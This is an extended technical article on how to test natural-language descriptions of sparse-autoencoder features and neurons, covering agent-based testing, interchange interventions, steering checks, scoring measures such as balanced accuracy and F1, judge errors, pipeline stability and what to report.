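In a 2026 LessWrong post, Parkhamchuk and Payne first looked for faults in standard descriptions. They used EleutherAI's Delphi library to describe the first 50 features of a Gemma Scope SAE, then checked each description by hand and judged 19 to be faulty. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven were of features better described by their effect on the model's output, two were factually wrong, and three were unclear or too long. One of the factually wrong descriptions was "short substrings", for a feature that activates on tokens ending in "u".

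They then built an agent, using Claude Haiku 4.5, that could run four kinds of test on a description:

- **Positive tests** use texts that should activate the feature.
- **Negative tests** use texts that should not.
- **Paired tests** use minimal pairs.
- **Break tests** use unusual cases designed to refute the description.

In one case, the agent tested whether the word "video" alone would activate a feature. It wrote sentences about music videos, which use the word in another context, and predicted that the feature would stay off. Parkhamchuk and Payne report that the test showed the feature was for recorded evidence, not for videos in general.

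The music videos alone don't establish the whole of that description, however. These invented sentences show what each possible description predicts:

| Text | Any video | Video evidence | Recorded evidence | Any evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The jury watched a video of the robbery" | On | On | On | On |
| "The band released a music video" | On | Off | Off | Off |
| "The jury heard a tape of the phone call" | Off | Off | On | On |
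| "The jury examined a bloodstained glove" | Off | Off | Off | On |

If the feature stays off on the music video, this rules out only "any video." The tape then distinguishes "video evidence" from the two broader descriptions, "recorded evidence" and "evidence in general," and the glove distinguishes between those two. The tester should also try a recording outside a courtroom, such as a leaked tape in a newspaper story, to check whether the feature depends on the legal setting.

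The agent corrected some faulty descriptions in this way. For example, Delphi had described one feature as responding to the word "on", but the agent found that it responds to words about television. The agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature, thousands of times more than Paulo and colleagues' one-shot descriptions.

### Careful descriptions with low scores

Parkhamchuk and Payne also asked experienced interpretability researchers to describe features. The researchers could write their own test prompts and change a feature's activation to see its effects. These are the average scores on the 27 features that all three methods described:

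| Method | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Best on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0 | 58.9 | 85.9 | 67.6 | 1 feature |
| Agent | 80.9 | 76.5 | 87.5 | 81.6 | 13 features |
| One-shot (Delphi) | 85.1 | 78.8 | 87.5 | 83.8 | 13 features |

The agent did no better than a method that ran no tests, which may mean that the tests add little. But the agent often used its tests poorly. On one feature, it ran five rounds of tests and then rephrased the description 45 times, trying to raise the score by 2%. It also forgot early findings during long runs, and sometimes found the right description and then made it worse. The result therefore reflects this agent's limits more than the value of the tests. A stronger model might use the tests better, as GPT-5 apparently did in Han, Xu and colleagues' study.

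Parkhamchuk and Payne offer weak evidence that the features themselves limit the scores. More than 98% of activations are well below the top, and these weaker activations look much noisier. A feature with no clean boundary may have no accurate one-sentence description, however many tests someone runs. In support of this, the best method's average score was 91.6 for features that mostly activate on one token and 76.7 for those that activate on many different tokens, though each group has only five features.

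But messy features don't explain why the experts did so much worse. On the five features that mostly activate on one token, the experts averaged 70.0, compared with 89.5 for the one-shot method. These features have fairly clear patterns, so a careful person should have described them well. The automated methods may also have room to improve. A simple script that tried several styles of description and kept the highest-scoring one beat both methods, although choosing by score inflates its result.

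The third reading is that the judge handles qualified descriptions badly. The best evidence is a feature for which Delphi's description, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. The human description, which specified activation on "so" or "thus" in "so far" or "thus far" and on "to" in "to date", scored 59%. Every text that fits Delphi's description also fits the human one, and few unrelated texts contain "thus far" or "to date". If the judge had applied the human description correctly, that description should have scored about as well, so the problem was probably the judge.

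Even a correct qualification can raise a description's score only slightly on a test like this. Suppose that 3% of the activating texts contain "thus far" or "to date" and the rest contain "so far". Mentioning the rarer phrases can raise balanced accuracy by at most 1.5 points. If the longer wording also makes the judge reject 10% of the other activating texts, that lowers balanced accuracy by nearly 5 points, so the more accurate description scores lower overall.

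The embedding scores fit this reading too, since the experts were only 1.6 points behind on them, compared with about 27 points on detection. But the embedding score may be too crude to detect real differences between descriptions. Some of the human descriptions may also be wrong. One scored 30.5% on detection, well below chance, although Parkhamchuk and Payne say it was accurate when they tested it by hand.

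The judge seems to be the best explanation for the experts' low scores, while the agent's similarity to the one-shot method has several possible causes. The agent received detection and fuzzing scores as it worked, so it had little reason to keep a qualification that lowered them. Parkhamchuk and Payne observed that its descriptions came to resemble Delphi's.

A follow-up could distinguish between these explanations by giving the same descriptions and texts to people. The texts should include near misses and rare cases like "to date", so that an accurate qualification can help. If people apply the human descriptions correctly, the automated judge misapplied them. If the human descriptions still do badly, the experts probably misunderstood the features, or the features have no boundary that a short description can express.

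### Separate texts for revision and testing

The writer should test any revised description, including one narrowed after a miss, on new texts set aside before the revision starts.

This is especially important when an agent tries many versions. Suppose five descriptions are each right on 80% of texts. If each gets its own 24 test texts, as in Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's method, its score has a standard error of about 8 points. The highest of the five scores will be, on average, 9 or 10 points above the true accuracy.

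The agent can keep every version along with the texts that led to each change. After the last revision, the tester can compare the original with one chosen revision on the texts set aside. This also catches revisions that made a good description worse, which the agent may miss if it compares each version only with the previous one.

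## Checking whether the boundary matters to the model's output

The tests so far show when a feature activates, but not whether anything later in the model depends on it. The deadline feature could activate on every deadline and nothing else even if no later layer used its direction. Editing the text can't settle whether the model uses the feature. Changing "due" to "out" switches the feature off and may change the model's next words, but it also changes other things the model computes from the sentence, and those could be what changed the output.

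Information that is easy to read from a model can have little influence on its output. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, trained linear probes to read a target variable from six open models in the Pythia family, each at eight points in training. The probes were almost perfect from the first checkpoint, with an AUROC of at least 0.99. Xun then added each probe's direction to the activations and measured the change in the model's preference for the right answer. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, the probe's direction had no more effect than random directions of the same size. In four of the other five, it made the answers worse. The models may still have used the information through other directions, because the best direction for reading a variable need not be the one that later layers use.

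### Swapping a value between two inputs

To test use directly, the tester has to change the feature's value and leave the text alone. Huang and colleagues do this with an interchange intervention, which copies a value from one run of the model into another. For a neuron with the description "years", it works as follows:

1. Choose a task that depends on the concept and that the model always gets right, such as completing "The year after 2023 is".
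2. Run the model on a source input, "The year after 2000 is", and store the neuron's activation at a chosen token, such as the year.
3. Run the model on the base input, "The year after 2023 is", but put the stored activation in place of the neuron's own. Later layers then compute their values from the altered state.
4. Read the next token. If it is "2001", the neuron carried the year that the model used. If it is "2024" or anything else, the swap failed.

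If $M(b)$ is the model's output on base $b$ and $a(s)$ is the neuron's activation on source $s$, the description passes when

$$M_{a \leftarrow a(s)}(b) = M(s)$$

for every pair of inputs.

Both inputs in this example contain a year, so the swap tests whether the neuron carries *which* year it is. A neuron that activates equally on every year would fail this test even if the model relied on it to recognise years, because swapping two equal values changes nothing. The tester should choose a base and a source on opposite sides of a boundary to test it.

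For the deadline feature, the source could be "The report is due on Friday" and the base "The report was read on Friday", each followed by a question about whether anyone has to do something by Friday. If replacing the base's activation at "Friday" with the source's changes the answer from "no" to "yes", the difference across the boundary can affect the output.

### Neurons chosen by description

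Huang and colleagues ran interchange interventions on GPT-2 XL for six concepts, which together covered about 27% of OpenAI's descriptions. Each concept had two tasks, with 256 pairs of inputs per task. One of the number tasks was to convert miles to kilometres, and one of the location tasks was to name a country's capital.

The researchers ranked the neurons in a layer, swapped the top K% together and counted the share of pairs in which the output became the expected one. They varied K from 1 to 100 and compared three rankings:

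- **By description**, using GPT-4's score for how well the concept describes the neuron.
- **By correlation**, favouring neurons with high activations on the concept's tokens and low activations on the other tokens in the test inputs.
- **At random.**

Neurons chosen by correlation did far better than those chosen by description, which did about as well as random ones. Descriptions beat random choice only for numbers, and even there they fell far short of correlation. The correlation ranking had an advantage because it used the test inputs themselves, but its success still shows that activations can help find neurons that matter. The descriptions had lost much of this information, which is unsurprising given how often they were wrong in the audit of the same model's neurons.

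Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour. In the first layer, 80% of the effect came from the top 20% of neurons by correlation, which is still 1,280 neurons. In the middle and later layers, swaps had an effect only when they covered several consecutive layers.

These are results from 2023 on a model from 2019, and later work has found much smaller groups. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. They used minimal pairs such as "The parents", which calls for "are", and "The parent", which calls for "is". If $a$ is a neuron's activation and $m$ is the model's preference for one verb form over the other, the neuron's score is

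$$\big(a(x) - a(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}.$$

A boundary test measures only how much the activation differs between the two inputs. How strongly the output depends on that activation is a separate factor, estimated from a simplified version of the model.

About 200 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb. Holding all the others at their average activations left the model's preference almost intact, and holding these 200 at their averages removed nearly all of it. Part of the improvement over the 2023 results probably comes from choosing neurons by their effect on the output, though the model and tasks also differ. The choice still depends on a group of neurons, so a precise description of one neuron may explain little of what the model does.

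### Misleading swaps and removals

A swap can succeed through a route that the model does not normally use. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, the October 2026 survey, illustrates this with an example based on an argument by Makelov and colleagues. In the example, a model's internal state is $(2, 0, 1)$ on the source and $(0, 0, 0)$ on the base, and its output is the sum of the second and third numbers, so the outputs are 1 and 0. The first number differs between the inputs but has no effect on the output. Changing the second number would affect the output, but it is 0 on both inputs.

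Suppose a feature's direction mixes the first two numbers equally. Swapping its value changes the base state to $(1, 1, 0)$, and the output becomes 1, matching the source. The swap passes the test even though the third number, which normally causes the change in output, has not changed. Swapping the first and second numbers separately reveals the problem, because neither swap changes the output.

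Removing a feature can understate its importance. If another feature carries the same information, the output may stay the same even though the model normally uses both. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) describes three such features in the small model Qwen3-1.7B. Suppressing any one of them left recipes and car-repair instructions intact, but suppressing all three filled some of these texts with placeholder words.

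Suppressing three features also disturbs the model more than suppressing one, so the researchers compared it with changing random directions that distorted the activations by the same amount. Placeholder text appeared in 7 of 72 completions when the three features were suppressed and in 6 of 2,400 when random directions were changed, so the damage depended on which directions they changed. Changing random directions also reduced the variety of the model's vocabulary by about a third, an effect the researchers would have attributed to the features if they had compared only with the unedited model.

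SAE features need another precaution, because an SAE rebuilds the model's activation $x$ only approximately. If the tester replaces $x$ with an edited reconstruction, the output can change because of the reconstruction error, even if the feature does nothing. The survey recommends adding the error back, which for one feature is the same as changing only its own contribution:

$$x' = x + (f_i' - f_i)\,d_i$$

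Here $f_i$ is the feature's activation, $f_i'$ its new value and $d_i$ its direction. If the new value equals the old one, the formula returns $x$ exactly, so this null edit should leave the output unchanged. The new value should also be one the feature takes on real text. An interchange intervention meets this condition, though the swapped value can still combine unnaturally with the base input's other activations.

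### The same feature in different contexts

Even a well-controlled effect may hold only for the prompts tested. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same feature in up to 64 contexts and recorded how the model's scores for all possible next tokens changed. They used Gemma-2-2B with three types of SAE. To keep reconstruction error out of the comparison, they used the reconstructed activation both with and without the feature.

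If $\Delta_i$ is the list of score changes in context $i$, and there are $n$ contexts, the average similarity between contexts is

$$\frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq k} \cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_k).$$

This is near 1 if removing the feature always pushes the output in the same direction.

The researchers chose one group of features for its role in recalling which country a city is in. Features in the second group were active on at least 90% of the examples in tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. Only 25 of about 10,600 country features with enough data had a single consistent direction, as did 3 of the 239 features from the other tasks. Between 14% and 36% of the country features, depending on the SAE, had effects confined to a few directions. Most of the rest had diffuse effects or fitted none of the researchers' categories.

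A feature with inconsistent effects can still be important. On one task, removing nine features from the second group together cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine others with similar activations left it at 93.6% on average. A feature that helps the model copy a word should promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so its effects differ even though its function is the same. The measure also covers the whole vocabulary, so a steady effect on one important token could be masked by varying effects on thousands of others. A tester who cares about a particular answer should record its score separately.

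A feature can also affect concepts other than the one that activates it. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) labelled sentences for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. Most SAE features tracked only one of these properties, but steering a feature often changed several. So even if a feature has a clean boundary around the past tense, amplifying it may change more than the tense.

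### Features better described by what they promote

Some features have a clear effect on the output that their activating texts do not suggest. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) describe one in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. It activates mainly on sentences about business and financial competition, but amplifying it promotes the concept of war in the output. Together, the activating texts and the output effect suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Editing the inputs could show exactly which kinds of competition activate the feature without revealing its connection to war.

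Gur-Arieh and colleagues use two methods to describe how a feature affects the model's output. The first method multiplies the feature's direction by the weights the model uses to score next tokens, and lists the tokens with the highest and lowest results. The second amplifies the feature on random prompts and lists the tokens whose scores change most. A language model then turns either list into a description.

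To test a description of a feature, the researchers amplified that feature and two random ones, and a judge chose which of the three sets of generated text matched the description. For one group of Gemma-2 SAE features, the judge was right 49% of the time with descriptions from activating texts, and 55% and 57% of the time with the two output-based kinds, compared with 33% for guessing. Descriptions from activating texts were better at predicting which inputs activate the feature, and combining the sources usually gave the best results on both tests.

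Minimal pairs can be especially misleading for features that predict the next word. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes a feature that strongly promotes the word "hair", although none of its top activating tokens was among the words it promotes. Suppose such a feature activates on "long" in "She brushed her long hair". Changing "hair" to "coat" cannot affect that activation, because the changed word comes later, so a tester might conclude that the feature has nothing to do with hair. The feature would also seem to miss "Hair grows slowly", where no earlier word makes "hair" a likely next word.

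Arad and colleagues also found the reverse, a feature that activates on the word "primary" but does little to promote it. When they amplified the feature strongly, the model repeated "school", as if continuing from "primary". Across two Gemma 2 models, features in early layers tended to match the words that activate them, while features in late layers tended to match the words they promote. Few features did both. A tester can therefore use a feature's layer as a first indication of which kind of description to try.

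Output descriptions can also suggest inputs to test. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used them to write prompts for SAE features with no known activating text. The prompts activated 62% of the features from the model's main stream of activations and 9% of those from its neuron layers. Most of these features activated on a prompt containing only a start-of-text marker and one token. Models often behave unusually at the start of a text, so the tester should check that the same token activates the feature in an ordinary sentence.

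### When activations are enough

A monitor that flags texts about deadlines only needs a feature whose activation tracks deadlines, whether or not the model uses that feature. Activation tests on realistic texts, including near misses, are therefore enough. Xun similarly says that monitoring may be viable long before steering is. The survey advises comparing such a detector with a probe trained on the original activations, since the probe may do better when the concept is known in advance. If the monitor is meant to predict the model's behaviour, the tester should compare activations with what the model later does, because a feature that detects text *about* deception may stay off when the model deceives.

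Activation tests are not enough for someone who plans to edit or steer a feature, or to use it to explain the model's answers. Choosing features by their effect on the output can improve steering. Arad and colleagues raised the average AxBench steering score in one layer of Gemma-2-9B from 0.29 to 0.55 by dropping features that did little to promote their associated words. But a feature's effect on the output does not establish what activates it, as the steering results for reasoning features showed. A feature that will be both read and steered therefore needs both activation and output tests.

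The tester should also try several steering strengths. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied a Qwen feature whose top texts contain disclaimers, such as a model saying that it is an AI. Without steering, 87.5% of replies to questions about the model's identity contained a disclaimer. With the feature amplified at the highest strength, none did. At half that strength, the model wrote like a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of these replies were fully coherent. Automatic checks can miss such damage. In some runs, the usual detectors for repetition and short replies found no problems, even though the vocabulary was only a third as varied as normal.

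## Scoring the tests and reporting them

Suppose that a tester has finished collecting texts for the deadline feature and counts how often each kind activates it:

| Texts | Feature on | Feature off |
|---|---|---|
| 20 deadlines | 18 | 2 |
| 20 random texts | 0 | 20 |
| 20 hard negatives | 7 | 13 |

Balanced accuracy is 95% with the random texts as negatives (the average of 90% and 100%) and 77.5% with the hard negatives (the average of 90% and 65%). The feature and its description are the same in both cases, so neither figure is very informative unless the report also includes the source of the negatives.

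### From the test set to ordinary text

A third of the tester's texts contain deadlines, but very few ordinary texts do. Suppose that 1 text in 1,000 contains a deadline, 10 resemble one, and the other 989 never activate the feature. The share of activations that are deadlines is then

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{1 \times 0.90}{1 \times 0.90 + 10 \times 0.35 + 989 \times 0} = \frac{0.9}{4.4} \approx 20\%.$$

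About four in five activations on ordinary text would be false alarms. Precision is much higher, at 72%, on the test set of deadlines and hard negatives, where 18 of the 25 texts that activate the feature are deadlines. F1 also depends on the mix of texts. It is 0.95 with the random negatives, 0.80 with the hard ones and 0.33 at natural frequencies.

The calculation requires an estimate of how common each kind of text is, which can be hard to get for a rare concept. To check specificity more directly, the tester can read a random sample of the corpus texts that activate the feature and count how many involve deadlines. If the share is far from 20%, the hard negatives probably don't represent the texts that cause false alarms in practice. This method doesn't work for sensitivity, because the tester has to find deadlines without using the feature.

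### What zero out of twenty allows

The calculation also assumes that the other 989 texts never activate the feature, and 20 random texts are far too few to show this. If the feature activates on a share $p$ of such texts, the chance of seeing no activations in 20 is $(1-p)^{20}$. This chance falls to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.14.$$

A result of 0 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%, the one-sided 95% confidence limit. At that rate, the 989 texts would produce about 138 false alarms, and specificity would be 0.6% instead of 20%.

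When no text in a large sample of $n$ activates the feature, the upper limit on its activation rate is roughly $3/n$. If none of 3,000 random texts activate it, the limit is 0.1%, or about one extra false alarm per 1,000 texts. That would lower specificity to 17% at worst, if the other estimates are right. The test is easy to run because somebody has to read only the texts that activate the feature.

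The other two counts are also uncertain. The feature activated on 18 of 20 deadlines, so its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%. It activated on 7 of 20 hard negatives, so the true rate could be anywhere from 18% to 57%, and that uncertainty alone could put specificity anywhere from 33% down to 14%. If the feature had activated on 35 of 100 hard negatives, the range for specificity would narrow to 25% down to 17%.

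### Pairs and edits that share a source

Now suppose that each hard negative is an edited copy of one of the deadlines, so the 40 texts form 20 minimal pairs. The totals of 18 and 7 don't show how many pairs flipped. Here are two possible results with the same totals:

| Deadline | Edited copy | Result A | Result B |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | 11 | 13 |
| On | On | 7 | 5 |
| Off | Off | 2 | 0 |
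| Off | On | 0 | 2 |

A paired analysis uses the pairs that changed. If the edit had no systematic effect, changes in the two directions would be equally likely. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 11 to 0 would then be about 0.1%, and about 0.7% for 13 to 2 (result B). Both results are good evidence that the edit matters, but result B includes two reversals that the tester should read.

This test shows only that the edit has some effect. To isolate the effect of the deadline, the tester should pair each edited text with its control text instead.

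Pairing also makes comparisons of activation strength more precise. Suppose activations have a standard deviation of 1 within both the control texts and the edited texts, and activations on the two versions of a sentence have a correlation of 0.8. With 20 pairs, the standard error of the average difference is 0.14. An analysis that ignored the pairing would give 0.32, because it would treat differences between the source sentences as noise.

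Several edits of one source text are not independent, however. If the feature activates on "The shop is shut on Friday", it will probably activate on "The store is shut on Friday" too. When each source has $m$ edits, and the results of edits from the same source have a correlation of $\rho$, $n$ texts carry about as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Twenty hard negatives made from four sources, with a correlation of 0.5, are therefore worth about seven. It is better to edit 20 sources once than four sources five times.

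When there are many sources, the tester can calculate a confidence interval by resampling them. The tester draws sources at random with replacement, keeps all the edits of each one, recalculates the score and repeats this a thousand times. The interval spans the middle 95% of these scores. The tester should also keep together sentences from one template, or texts that a language model wrote in one batch.

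### Separate tallies

The seven false alarms may have one main cause, which a total of 7 out of 20 would hide:

| Type of hard negative | Feature on |
|---|---|
| Something closes or ends on a named day | 6 of 7 |
| "Due" in another sense | 1 of 6 |
| A named day, with nothing due or closing | 0 of 7 |

The feature activates on most closures and on very little else. The mix of types also affects the estimate of specificity. In the test set, closures make up seven in 20 of the texts that resemble deadlines. If they made up one in ten, specificity would rise from 20% to about 37%.

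Tallies by activation band show whether a different threshold would help. Suppose 15 of the 18 correct activations are above 2, but only one of the seven false alarms is. Raising the threshold from 1 to 2 would lower sensitivity from 90% to 75% and raise specificity at natural frequencies from 20% to 60%. Someone building a monitor might accept more misses to get far fewer false alarms.

The meaning of an activation band depends on which texts the researchers rank. *FADE* ranks all texts in a corpus by activation and, after setting aside some of the highest activations, samples equally from the bottom 50%, the next 25%, the next 20% and the top 5%. If an SAE feature is active on 1% of texts, the lower three bands contain no activating texts, and activating texts make up only a fifth of the top band. To study weak activations of such a feature, the tester should divide only the activating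 texts into bands.

### Keeping some texts for the final score

The tally by type suggests a better description, "deadlines and days when something closes". Of the same texts, 27 now fit, and 24 of those activate the feature. Of the 13 remaining hard negatives, 12 do not activate it. Balanced accuracy rises from 77.5% to 91%. But the tester used these texts to revise the description, so the final score has to come from new ones.

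The same applies to a threshold that the tester chooses after seeing the results. In one experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues used a random 5% of the neurons to choose thresholds and other settings, and reported results for the remaining 95%. *FADE* uses one part of a large text collection to write descriptions and another part to test them. When a test includes edits, all versions of a source text should go into the same part. Otherwise, the final test may contain near-copies of sentences that shaped the description.

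### Which errors a score can detect

Researchers use the term "balanced accuracy" for two different measures. In the deadline example, the tester groups the texts by whether they contain a deadline and checks the feature's response. In a detection test, the researchers group the texts by whether they activate the feature and check the judge's answers. Oikarinen and colleagues call the first measure "inverse balanced accuracy" and found that the two measures detect opposite errors.

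They applied two sanity checks to 18 measures. One is the test described earlier, which adds as many wrong labels as there are correct ones and so makes the description too broad. The other removes half the correct labels at random, which makes it too narrow. A useful score should fall in both cases. These are the shares of neurons for which it did, averaged over vision and language models:

| Measure | Too narrow | Too broad |
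|---|---|---|
| Specificity alone | 99% | 0% |
| Sensitivity alone | 46% | 100% |
| Balanced accuracy, as in detection | 99% | 54% |
| Balanced accuracy, as in the deadline example | 64% | 99% |
| AUROC, as in detection | 95% | 59% |
| F1 | 94% | 100% |
| Correlation, uniform sample | 99% | 100% |
| Correlation, top and random texts | 88% | 60% |

Rare concepts cause most of the failures, for both narrow and broad descriptions. If a perfect deadline feature activates on 0.1% of texts and a description covers only half of those texts, the deadline version of balanced accuracy falls by just 0.00025.

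F1, correlation, cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, and intersection over union passed both checks. Intersection over union always ranks descriptions in the same order as F1. The most common evaluation with human raters did not pass both. Raters see the top activating inputs and judge whether they fit the description, which measures only specificity.

In a separate experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues tested whether each measure ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones for neurons with known functions, such as the outputs of an image classifier. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation scored highest, at 0.88, and F1 scored 0.81. Correlation on top and random texts scored 0.66. They warn that these neurons may differ from those inside a network, and that passing the two checks doesn't prove a measure is good.

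A measure that passes can still mislead when the sample is unrepresentative, as the three F1 scores for the deadline feature show. The tester can keep the hard negatives and extra activating texts, though. Oikarinen and colleagues note that correcting for the uneven sampling removes the bias, and the reweighting above does this.

### The same formula on different samples

*FADE* uses four scores because a description can fail in several ways. Clarity, described earlier, uses texts generated from the description. Two other scores use corpus texts that a judge rates 0 if the concept is absent, 1 if it is partly present and 2 if it is clearly present. *FADE* drops the texts rated 1.

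- *Responsiveness* measures how well activations separate texts with the concept from texts without it. It is $|2A - 1|$, where $A$ is the probability that a text with the concept has the higher activation.
- *Purity* is the average precision, which is high if the texts with the concept come first when the texts are ranked by activation.

The fourth score, *faithfulness*, measures how much changing the feature's activation can increase the concept's presence in the model's output. The researchers try several strengths and keep the largest increase, which tends to favor lucky results.

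The scores can help locate a fault. For example, one feature responds strongly to the word "each" but also to many unrelated words, which lowers its clarity and purity. Another has an overly broad description, and its responsiveness and purity are low.

Boggust and colleagues use the same scores in their tests of structured descriptions, but they say that responsiveness and purity favor descriptions that are slightly too broad and penalise narrow ones. This seems to contradict the second example. The difference can come from the sample. Here is the responsiveness of a perfectly reliable feature with a rare concept, counting ties as half:

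| Sample | Description fits only half the activating texts | Description also fits an equal number of silent texts |
|---|---|---|
| Natural frequencies | About 1 | 0.5 |
| 50 activating and 50 random texts | 0.67 | About 1 |

When texts are sampled at their natural frequencies, the score is low for the broad description but does not reveal the fault in the narrow one. Boggust and colleagues use 50 activating and 50 random texts. This reverses the result, because the random texts almost never include the silent texts that the broad description wrongly covers. Readers therefore can't tell from a score's name alone which errors it detects.

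The choice of score also affects the comparison between structured and English descriptions. On GPT-2, structured descriptions averaged 0.68 for clarity, close to the 0.70 for the better of the two English methods. For purity, they scored 0.66 against 0.78, and the purity gap was wider on both sets of Gemma 2 features. The paper's conclusion that the two kinds are about equally accurate therefore fits the clarity scores better than the purity scores. The judge learned the structured language from a short explanation and sometimes misread it, which may account for part of the gap.

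Their study with human participants has a different weakness, because its score is the gap between two activations. If a participant's best phrase reaches 12 and the near miss reaches 4, the score of 8 looks good, but the near miss is a false alarm if the threshold is 1. Taking the highest activation of three phrases also hides up to two that failed. Counting how many phrases fall on the correct side of the threshold would reveal both problems.

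### When the judge makes mistakes

A judge's errors matter most when a concept is rare. Suppose that one text in 1,000 mentions a deadline, and that the judge wrongly labels 1% of the other texts as mentioning one. The judge then adds about ten false deadlines for each real one, and the feature is off on nearly all of the false ones. If the feature's true sensitivity is 90%, its measured sensitivity would be about 8%.

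*FADE* tells the judge to choose the lower rating when unsure, which should reduce such errors. It also compares several models with GPT-4o on the same texts to see how much the choice of judge matters. GPT-4o mini gave the same rating for 93% of the texts that GPT-4o rated 0 and 79% of those it rated 2, but only 45% of the borderline texts, which it rated 1. Dropping the borderline texts makes the scores more reliable, but also removes many of the cases that matter most in a boundary test.

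The judge and GPT-4o can agree and both be wrong, so the tester should also compare the judge's labels with blind human labels on a sample that includes many borderline texts.

### How much the pipeline changes the score

In the July 2026 study by van der Ben and colleagues, pipeline choices explained more of the variation in detection and three other scores than the SAE's design did. The researchers used SAEs on Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, aimed for about 250 features per experiment, and changed one thing at a time. They tried four corpora, five random samples of activating texts, two models for writing descriptions, three paraphrases of each description, and three SAE designs. Gemini Flash was always the judge.

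Their main measure is the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. It is near 1 if a feature keeps its score when the pipeline changes, and they call values below 0.5 poor.

| What changed | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
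| Sample of activating texts | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Model writing the description | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Wording of the description | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

Rewording a description hardly changes its score, but testing on a new sample of texts can change it a lot. The ten best features from one sample overlap with the ten best from another about as much as expected by chance. For one Pythia feature, five samples produced nearly identical descriptions, but their simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Even the average simulation score on Pythia ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 across the five samples, while the average detection score stayed between 0.61 and 0.63.

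The shares of variation are approximate, and the paper gives two different figures for some of them. For detection on Apertus, the corpus accounts for 50% of the variation and the SAE's design for 11% in the main text, but the appendix gives 46% and 15%.

Small tests probably explain part of the instability. The detection test used at most ten activating texts and ten random ones per feature. If a score of 0.62 came from a judge accepting about a quarter of the activating texts and rejecting all the random ones, chance alone would give each score a standard error of about 0.07. That is larger than the standard deviation of scores across features, which was 0.05 to 0.06. A test this small can hardly distinguish one feature from another, even with a perfectly stable pipeline. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 would take about 115 activating texts per feature.

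None of the four scores used a deliberately chosen set of hard negatives, so the study doesn't show how stable a boundary test would be. A tester can find out by repeating the whole test with new texts. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating it with new random samples first, because this check takes the fewest resources and often reveals the most instability.

### What to report

The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* grades the evidence for a description. Selected activating examples count as weak evidence, correct predictions on unseen positive and negative texts as moderate, and tests with hard negatives and counterexamples as stronger. A reader can apply these grades only if the report explains how the tester obtained the texts. Van der Ben and colleagues also ask researchers to report the corpus, the number of activating examples and how they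 chose them, the number of random samples, the model that wrote the descriptions, and at least one measure of stability.

For a boundary test, the report should give the raw counts for each type of text, along with:

- **Threshold.** State the value, whether the tester chose it before seeing the results, and how the counts change at one other value.
- **Source of negatives.** Say whether they are random texts, search results, edits or generated texts, how many sources they come from, and what natural frequencies any reweighting assumes.
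- **Number of attempts.** Count every text tried, including those that found no error. Seven false alarms in 20 attempts suggest a very different feature from seven in 200.
- **Judge.** Name the person or model that decided which texts fit, give the instructions, and report agreement on a sample that includes borderline cases.
- **Failed edits.** Say how many edits the tester discarded, why, and whether this happened before running the model. If the 20 hard negatives were left from 25 edits, the false-alarm rate for all 25 could be anywhere from 28% to 48%.
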